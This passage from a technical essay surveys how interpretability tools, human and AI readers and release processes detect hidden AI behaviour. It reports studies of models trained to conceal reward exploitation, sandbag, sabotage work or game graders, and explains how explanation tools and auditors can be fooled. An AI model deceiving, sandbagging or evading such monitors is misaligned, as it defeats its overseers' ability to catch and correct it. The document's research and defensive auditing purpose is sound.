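Here *h* is the original activation, scaled to a length of 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / *L*₀

*L*₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. If *L*₀ is 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 0.70.

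An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never had an activation in its prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each of a set of text snippets. They then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

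Next, during reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that allow a closer reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm start helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Neither stage checks whether a description is true. The warm start consists of guesses by a model that never sees the activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

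### What it found in Claude

In the most convincing case study, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This confirmation came from the training data, so it didn't depend on the NLA being right.

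In another case, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers tested whether this plan affected the output:

1. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and subtracted one vector from the other.
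3. They added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the line, and let the model continue.

This worked roughly half the time, and the model rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Some of the other completions were garbled. Completely replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change might just have made that word more likely. Another test avoided this problem by having a user ask for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference, odd answers became more common than when they added a random vector. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was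 using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

Anthropic's auditing test was closer to real oversight. Agents without access to the training data uncovered a model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% of the time with other tools. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if it discovered that the target was knowingly exploiting errors in its reward. Success rates of 12% to 15% are too low for a developer to rely on a single audit. If runs were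 independent, ten runs with an NLA would include at least one success 72% to 80% of the time. The developer would then have one or two correct reports and eight or nine wrong ones, and would need another way to tell them apart.

The choice of layer also mattered a lot. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a relevant feature. Explanations from NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Auditors of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also gave no benefit when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, because the agents quickly found the invented documents by searching for "reward model".

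### False claims and missing ones

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another language model to check the Opus 4.6 explanations against the text that had produced the activations. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. A typical error was to name a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that chronicle.

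Tools for smaller models are less accurate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. But a language model that saw only the explanations could pick the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. An explanation can therefore be very informative even if most of its claims are false.

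An "unsupported" detail can still be right about the model, because an activation might encode a guess about something the text never mentions. A correct description of that guess would count as unsupported. This can't explain contradictory details, such as three different "real names" for the same person in one explanation.

More training doesn't solve the problem of false claims. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, false claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same for Claude.

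A direct reward for true claims helps. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model reward claims that the text confirmed and penalise those it contradicted. Using this reward only at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made the explanations vague, presumably because a vague statement is hard to contradict. The reward also improves only the claims that someone can check against the text, and auditors care most about claims that can't be checked this way.

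Explanations also leave things out. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, and the NLA detected less test-awareness than the model openly expressed in its text. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, and even tokens next to the relevant passage produced explanations that didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as a backdoor's trigger, which other methods might still detect.

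### The false-start test

In 2026, researchers tested how much an NLA depends on its warm start. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They started one with ordinary descriptions and another with descriptions that they had asked Claude to make related to the text but false. They counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
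|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but the one with the false start still made only about a tenth as many plausible claims as the other. An auditor who chose between them by reconstruction score would have little reason to prefer either.

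The researchers offer two possible reasons. Even when trying to write false descriptions, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that part of an explanation matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each description reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the topic in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

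Other versions of the test were more reassuring. When every description in the warm start ended with a call to destroy Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. It also removed almost all expressions of love for Carthage that Claude had added to the descriptions. Training seems to remove a bias that wastes space, but it can keep a falsehood that helps identify the activation.

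This was a small test on a fairly old model, with a fifth of the documents Anthropic used. Even the ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so a frontier model's NLA might respond differently to a false start. But the Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. Comparing scores across models is risky, but this comparison gives no reason to think the score measures truth in larger models either.

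### Why a good score does not certify a true explanation

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its plot.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of this. Suppose that a verbalizer swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing the activations. Anyone who reads the explanations gets the opposite message, but the reconstructions and their score stay the same, so even a perfect score can't rule out such a swap.

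The proof shows what could happen, so Denamganaï also tested what readers learn from real explanations. For each of about 100 conversations, he had a language model write a short true account and up to eight false versions, each with one or two facts changed. A second language model then tried to pick out the true account using only an NLA explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation. A score of 0% meant it did no better than with an explanation of a different conversation, and 100% meant a perfect result. The explanations scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and 26% for Gemma-3-12B, while the transcript scored almost 100%. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an account came from.

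An auditor who reads explanations for many tokens would probably do better than this. The transcript's near-perfect score was also partly built in, because Denamganaï had used a model that read the transcript to reject unsuitable rivals. Still, recognising a conversation falls far short of knowing what is true about it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed 1,517 specific claims in a released NLA's explanations to false alternatives, one at a time, and measured how much each change worsened the reconstruction. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases in which the activation was known to contain the information. But paraphrasing the explanations had little effect on reconstruction, while hiding their content words made it much worse, so the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly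 on the general topic.

Reconstruction can even fail to reward a true and useful statement. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the description doesn't lower the reconstructor's best possible error. In general, that error is 2 − 2‖*μ*‖, where *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit the description, so a description that leaves the average unchanged gets no extra reward.

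Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. "Horizontal" now helps because it rules out directions that the noisy copy leaves open. In three open models, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%. The descriptions kept about the same amount of useful information, but most claims still lacked support.

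Auditors can learn facts about a conversation by reading the transcript, so explanations are most valuable for facts about the model's own processing. The evidence that they reveal such facts is mixed. Denamganaï tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing had better results with information that a model picks up but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text.

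### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has less room to produce made-up content than an NLA, because it can only combine features it has already learned. But those features or their labels can be wrong.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features make better detectors than raw activations. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe on each of 113 classification tasks, then added probes built on the features and used whichever method did best on validation data. With plenty of training data, this procedure selected the new probes for 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The features also didn't help when examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

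They also performed poorly under distribution shift. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. Labels were another source of error. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor who searched the labels for Italy would have missed it.

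Sparse autoencoders are more useful when auditors don't yet know which property a probe should detect. One feature showed that the AI-written texts in a dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a detector could tell them apart without learning anything about style. Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could also have discovered this with an ordinary probe, but the features made it easy to notice.

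Features can also be used to check other tools, as they were when Opus 4.6 misreported a calculation. But they didn't reliably help in the auditing test with the fictional Oxford study. Agents found a feature for one of the target's odd habits, putting chocolate in recipes, but found nothing that explained why the target had such habits.

### An earlier generation of explanation tools

Before language models became the main concern, auditors often used LIME and SHAP to examine systems that make decisions about loans or prisoners. These tools change the details of a case many times, record how the decision changes, and fit a simple model that shows how much each detail mattered. They need only the system's outputs. By 2020, researchers had shown that a dishonest company could fool these tools by building a system that recognizes the altered cases, which often look unlike real ones, and treats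 them differently.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes a defence that compares the system's decision on each altered case with its decisions on the most similar real cases. If the decisions differ much more often for altered cases than for real ones, the company may be hiding something. The auditor can also discard the suspicious cases and generate new ones until the explanation is based on realistic examples.

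Carmichael and Scheirer tested the defence on data about reoffending, credit and crime, using three honest systems and five dishonest ones for each tool. With a suitable threshold, it separated the honest systems from the dishonest ones perfectly, and it revealed that a system for predicting reoffending relied on race. Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but LIME needed one between 0.11 and 0.12, which an auditor would have been unlikely to choose in advance. Carmichael and Scheirer didn't test a company that cheats only occasionally, and they note that LIME and SHAP can be unreliable even when nobody is cheating.

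Developers of language models have since turned to tools that read activations and don't need artificial cases. LIME and SHAP fit a simple model from scratch for each decision, but a sparse autoencoder or an NLA is trained beforehand, so its faults can affect every explanation it produces.

### A procedure for checking an explanation tool

1. Start with cases where you know the answer. Bazzani and Mossing's tests are a good model. Besides hidden knowledge, they cover whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, and whether the model invented a result after a tool failed. Include cases with nothing wrong, and count both missed problems and false alarms. Each model needs its own tests, because Claude Opus 4.8 can work out from the text alone much of what Qwen3-8B could not report. Try several layers as well. Use these results, and not the reconstruction score, to decide when to stop training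 the tool. Every test score improved in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but some fell over the next 400 while reconstruction kept improving.

2. Train a control that should fail. Give a second copy of the tool a warm start with false descriptions, and run every test on both copies. If the control does about as well as the real tool on some test, that test is no reason to trust the real one. The reconstruction score fails this check, at 0.68 against 0.70, while the share of plausible claims passes. Training a control can be expensive, since reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took 16 processors a day and a half. A cheaper control is to give readers an explanation from a different conversation. In Denamganaï's test on Qwen, the reader scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. More than half of its apparent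 success came from clues in the accounts themselves.

3. Look for claims that recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, and found that claims which appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. They also trust themes more than details. Decide how many repetitions to require before reading the explanations, or it will be tempting to settle for however many a striking claim happens to have. Repetition is not independent confirmation, because a bias from the warm start could appear at every token.

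4. Test whether the claim affects what the model does. One way is to edit the explanation and apply the difference, as with the couplet. Compare the result with a random change of the same size and with an edit to an unrelated claim. A failed attempt is only weak evidence against a claim, because the method worked just half the time even on a well-chosen example. It is often easier to change the prompt. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, so the researchers changed it to champagne. The model still answered in Russian, which ruled out the most obvious cue.

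5. Confirm important claims with a different method from a different source. Two NLAs with the same warm start may share the same errors. In Anthropic's work, Claude models wrote the warm start, checked the claims and graded the audits, so a check by another company's model would add more than another check by Claude. Training data, probes and attribution graphs are better still, because they don't rely on a verbalizer. Dingeto trained a small language model to keep chosen facts easy for a probe to read. A new probe could then distinguish true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. It did almost as well on false explanations edited to get a good reconstruction score. This works only for facts that someone has chosen in advance, and it requires changing how the developer trains the model.

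6. Sign the version that passed. The signature should cover both halves of an NLA, the warm-start data, the prompts and the choice of layer, as well as the version of the model that the auditors tested it on. For a sparse autoencoder, it should also cover the labels, because changing a label changes what auditors read even if the network stays the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs seem to work on later versions of the same model, but they didn't study this carefully. After each update, the auditors should therefore repeat at least the tests with known answers before using the tool again.

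## How to check the people and AI agents who read the evidence

An explanation tool can pass its tests and correctly indicate, in one line of its output, that a model is hiding something. A reader still has to find that line among thousands, understand it and be willing to report it. The reader might look only at the summary, accept a fluent but mistaken account of why the line is harmless, dismiss it too quickly after a week of false alarms, or prefer not to raise it just before a release. A second reader won't help if both tend to overlook the same kind of thing.

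Most experiments on readers concern overtrust, and the early ones used much simpler tools than auditors have now.

### Early experiments on overtrust

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use charts that show which features of a dataset drive a model's predictions. They had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of some high earners to 38, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

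Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half of them saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants, but rated it just as ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants thought it was ready, though nobody was pressing them to release it. Neither study included a group without charts, so they can't show whether the charts made people's judgement worse.

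In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people could see the model's formula. The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, probably because they had too much to look at.

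When participants wrote down their own estimates before they knew about the model, those who could see the formula corrected the mistake better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out the odd layout, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied 1,626 people working with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were, so blindly following it was no better than ignoring it. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%.

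The averages were similar because explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This improved their accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. For an auditor, accepting a false reassuring explanation is worse than rejecting a correct one, because it could put a dangerous model into use, while rejecting a correct one creates some extra work. A test of readers should therefore measure how often they accept wrong explanations, as well as how often they reach the right answer.

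### When explanations help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with newer language models. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. They were right 37% of the time on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. In the second, 100 people solved similar puzzles with an AI that was wrong 40% of the time. People who saw written explanations corrected 16% of its mistakes, while people who saw the probability the AI assigned to each option corrected 38%. With only 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

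The third experiment used LSAT questions and had 80 participants. The AI was again wrong 40% of the time, but written explanations helped a lot.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Correct AI answers accepted | AI mistakes corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
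| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. This was still an improvement, possibly because a written argument is easier to check against a written question than a description of a visual pattern is to check. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) similarly summarises earlier research as finding that explanations alone don't reduce overreliance, but can help if people have to engage with them, have something to gain, or find them easier to follow than the task itself.

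An auditor can check some explanations of activations against text. When an explanation describes a plan that the model never wrote down, the auditor has no such text, so the results from the visual puzzles are probably the better guide.

People also read less of the evidence when they are given an explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each checked eight claims. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open with a click. Of the people given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% or 57% of those given one, depending on the type of explanation. The groups accepted wrong verdicts about equally often (36% of the time overall), so the selective reading did no measurable harm. But the documents were short and on the same screen. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links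 to outside sources, only 10% to 28% did so. An auditor who has to request a transcript from another team will probably behave more like the people in those earlier studies.

Another option is to show readers similar past cases. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which this was the only kind of explanation that improved people's overall performance. An audit tool could place a suspicious activation beside the most similar activations from known honest and dishonest answers.

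### Tiredness and pressure

These experiments are less informative about fatigue. Warren's participants needed about 30 minutes and Bansal's about 15, and Bansal and colleagues reduced the number of LSAT questions partly to avoid tiring people. Reviewers of live traffic do the same work every day for months, and these studies don't show how fast their attention declines.

In the invented company, fewer than one in 1,000 of the probe's flags were correct, so a reviewer who received them directly could dismiss them all unread and be right more than 99.9% of the time. Nobody would tell the reviewer about the cases they missed. The second-stage classifier removes most of the false alarms, which protects reviewers' attention as well as saving compute.

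Pressure to deploy is harder to study in an experiment, because the volunteers have no product to launch. Kaur's participants leaned towards deployment even without that pressure, so a team with a deadline could well lean further towards it.

### The auditing game

An auditing game tests the whole investigation, including the readers. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. Because the organisers know what was planted, they can score the second team's conclusions, which they can't do in a real audit.

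In an influential 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so, much like the target in Anthropic's later test of natural language autoencoders. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective.

Auditors did much worse in a harder game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute led the project. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that didn't, and could give them odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors. The auditors, a blue team of similar size, had 160 person-hours to examine the models' answers, try different prompts and use deception probes. A judgment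 counted as correct if the team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an innocent model.

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but flagged all three innocent models. It then had another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, and got two right. If it had declared all five innocent without looking at them, it would have got three right, though it would have caught no sandbaggers.

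The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also responded to the harmless habits, and the team couldn't tell which results to trust. Many of the team's false alarms came from reading transcripts in which innocent models looked suspicious. Training was the most useful method. A single correct demonstration was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, although it sometimes improved innocent models too.

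In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had more success with an easier target. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri, an automated auditing agent, produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic.

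The agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the overall report left it out for two of the models, and the average scores looked normal. Clear examples of sabotage were lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which contained minor misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the agent had rated as bizarre.

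The test may have been easier than a real audit, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. But the benign versions misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to spot.

### AuditBench

Human auditors can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor to repeat the game thousands of times with different tools.

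They made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in certain situations. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues made four models. They taught the behaviour to two with example conversations and to the other two with invented documents that described it. They then trained all four not to confess, using a weaker method on one model in each pair and a stronger method on the other.

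The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
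| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's transcripts and summaries | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many different prompts and tried them all. Without it, the three best tools were no better than ordinary chat.

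The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

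Results for individual models sometimes differed greatly from the averages. One model was biased against regulating AI, and the investigator discovered this in only one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. But none of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers.

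Developers shouldn't rule out white-box tools because of these results. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle read activations from only 50 general prompts. If a behaviour appears only when a user claims to work at Anthropic, those activations may contain no sign of it. The tools might do better if the investigator could choose which activations they read.

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at why useful evidence often failed to help, and found three reasons.

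Investigator agents often didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could have the model continue plain text without a helper, the investigator never tried. When the investigator could choose how the model's reply began, it often picked words the model would probably have used anyway.

Noisy evidence also took time away from better work. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

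In other cases the agent had the right evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Kaur's data scientists made a similar mistake when they saw the jump at age 38 and didn't ask what had caused it.

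AuditBench's success rate measures how often an investigator finds a hidden behaviour but not how often it raises false alarms, because every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour and the investigator gets ten guesses. This gap matters for testing readers because false alarms were the bigger problem in Taylor's game, which included models without hidden behaviours.

### What a planted behaviour can show

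An auditor who finds most planted behaviours might find real ones less often. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, easily readable part of its activations. A behaviour that develops gradually throughout training might leave fainter traces.

Taylor's red team directly trained models to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about it in writing. A real sandbagger that planned its answers in text might be easier to catch than these models, unless it also adapted to the auditors.

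Even the ranking of tools may not carry over from test models to models with real hidden goals. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and tools that helped with the easiest group often made results worse for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a future model with a real hidden goal would resemble, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of planted behaviour.

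When readers are tested on planted behaviours, their failures are more informative than their successes. A reader who misses a planted behaviour despite clear evidence would probably also miss a real one that left similar evidence. Planted cases are also a fair way to compare two readers, as long as both get the same cases.

### AI readers from the same family

Developers use AI readers mainly because there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 4.8 involved about 2,600 investigation sessions. A person spending ten minutes on each would need almost 11 working weeks to read them all. AI readers can also be good at the job. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel.

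The AI model that reads the evidence is often closely related to the model it examines. According to the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic used the previous model, Opus 4.7, to summarise Opus 4.8's training transcripts and to score how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles. The two investigators in the automated audit were a version of Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may reflect the judge's biases. It checked whether the judge gave higher scores when told that the work was Claude's. This is a good test for favouritism, but it can't reveal problems that both models miss. If similar training has led both models to treat a certain bad behaviour as acceptable, the judge will pass it whether or not it is told that the work is Claude's. Agreement between two such models may reflect their similarity, so it adds little to what either one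 found.

Mythos Preview also reviewed a nearly final draft of the card. It judged the assessment mostly accurate and suggested improvements, including admitting that no evaluation tested whether the model was gaming its training. This comment was useful, but it again came from a model from the same family. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs ran outside tests, which were more independent but much smaller.

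Two other findings in the card show how much readers' conclusions depend on what they see and how they interpret it. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8's written reasoning discussed pleasing a grader in ways that didn't match the task's purpose. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, a tool that puts activations into words found signs that the model was aware of being graded. In about 0.5%, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. If the tool was right, a reader with only the written reasoning would have missed most of this.

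Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal signs of test-awareness, and the model became moderately more willing to help with misuse and more deceptive. Anthropic interprets this to mean that noticing a test may make the model slightly more honest. However, suppressing one of the meaningless patterns used for comparison reduced the model's mentions of being tested about as much as suppressing the real ones did. So either some of the model's good behaviour depends on noticing the test, or the method disturbs the model in ways that researchers don't understand. Both possibilities are reasons to be less confident in the card's conclusion that Opus 4.8's alignment risk is "very low", though neither makes the model unsafe.

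A developer can still reasonably have a model from the same family read the evidence first. In Treutlein's test, the agent read far more than a person could and described most individual transcripts correctly, but it failed to identify what mattered overall. So people should make that decision, or at least look at the transcripts behind it, and the developer shouldn't count a related model as an independent second opinion.

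### A procedure for checking readers

1. Mix known cases into each reader's ordinary work. Use transcripts and tool outputs from models with planted faults, together with similar material from clean models, and don't tell the readers which cases are tests. Some of the clean models should have strange but harmless habits, like the ones that misled Taylor's blue team. Include a few fluent explanations that are wrong, to measure overtrust. Record the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately for each reader, whether human or AI. Small tests give only a rough idea. If a reader catches 24 of 30 planted cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. If an AI agent writes summaries for people, check that the planted evidence is still there in the final report.

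2. Use a second reader who hasn't seen the first one's conclusions. If two readers each catch 60% of cases and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. But suppose that neither can recognise 30% of cases at all. Each can still have a detection rate of 60%, and together they will catch only about 69%. The planted cases make it possible to check for this. If each reader misses ten of 50 cases, independent readers should have about two misses in common. If they have eight in common, the second reader is adding very little, and the developer should look for a person or another company's model instead.

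3. Have readers write down their conclusions before they discuss them. It also helps if they read the transcript and record a first impression before they open the explanation, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants did with their own price estimates. They should give a probability, name the evidence for it, and note any later change of mind with the reason. Otherwise the most senior or most confident person in the room may settle the question, and nobody will know that there was a disagreement.

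4. Put the original evidence on the same screen as the explanation. Require readers to open some of it, including the highest-scoring transcripts on several different measures and a random sample of the low-scoring ones. The random sample is a check on the AI agent that did the ranking.

5. Limit the workload. On an ordinary day, the invented company's reviewers receive about 186 cases. At five minutes each, that is roughly five hours of reading for each of three people. If a flood of borderline requests brought 2,000 cases, the same three people would have 28 seconds for each. The company should decide beforehand how many cases a person may review in a day, and record any others as unread instead of letting people hurry through them. It can use the planted cases to see whether the limit is right, by comparing detection rates at the beginning and end of a shift. The same comparison between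 quiet weeks and the week before a release would give it a rough measure of what pressure does.

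## How to check the path from a finding to a decision

A company can release a model without acting on a real problem that its auditors found and reported accurately. Suppose that in 12 of 400 test transcripts, auditors at the invented company find signs in the model's activations that it is hiding failed work. Their report gives those numbers, but their manager's summary mentions "isolated signs of concealment", the slide for the release committee reads "no major concerns", and the published system card omits the subject. The committee never learns what the auditors found, even though nobody lied.

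### Where a finding can get lost

A finding usually passes through seven steps, and different people can interfere at each.

| Step | What can go wrong | Who could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Someone edits or deletes the entry, or the system never writes it | An insider with log access; the model, if it can reach the logs |
| Alert | The threshold is too high, or the alert goes to an inbox nobody reads | Engineers who set up the monitor |
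| Triage | A reader dismisses the alert, lowers its severity or files it with harmless cases | Tired reviewers; the AI agent that filters cases for them; users who flood the queue |
| Escalation | A manager softens the wording, or keeps asking for one more test | Managers responsible for the schedule |
| Release decision | The committee changes its standard after seeing the result, or decides before the finding arrives | Executives |
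| Publication | The company leaves the finding out, buries it or publishes it late | Executives, lawyers and communications staff |
| Outside evaluator or regulator | The company limits access or removes details, or the recipient does nothing | The company; an evaluator that hopes the company will invite it back |

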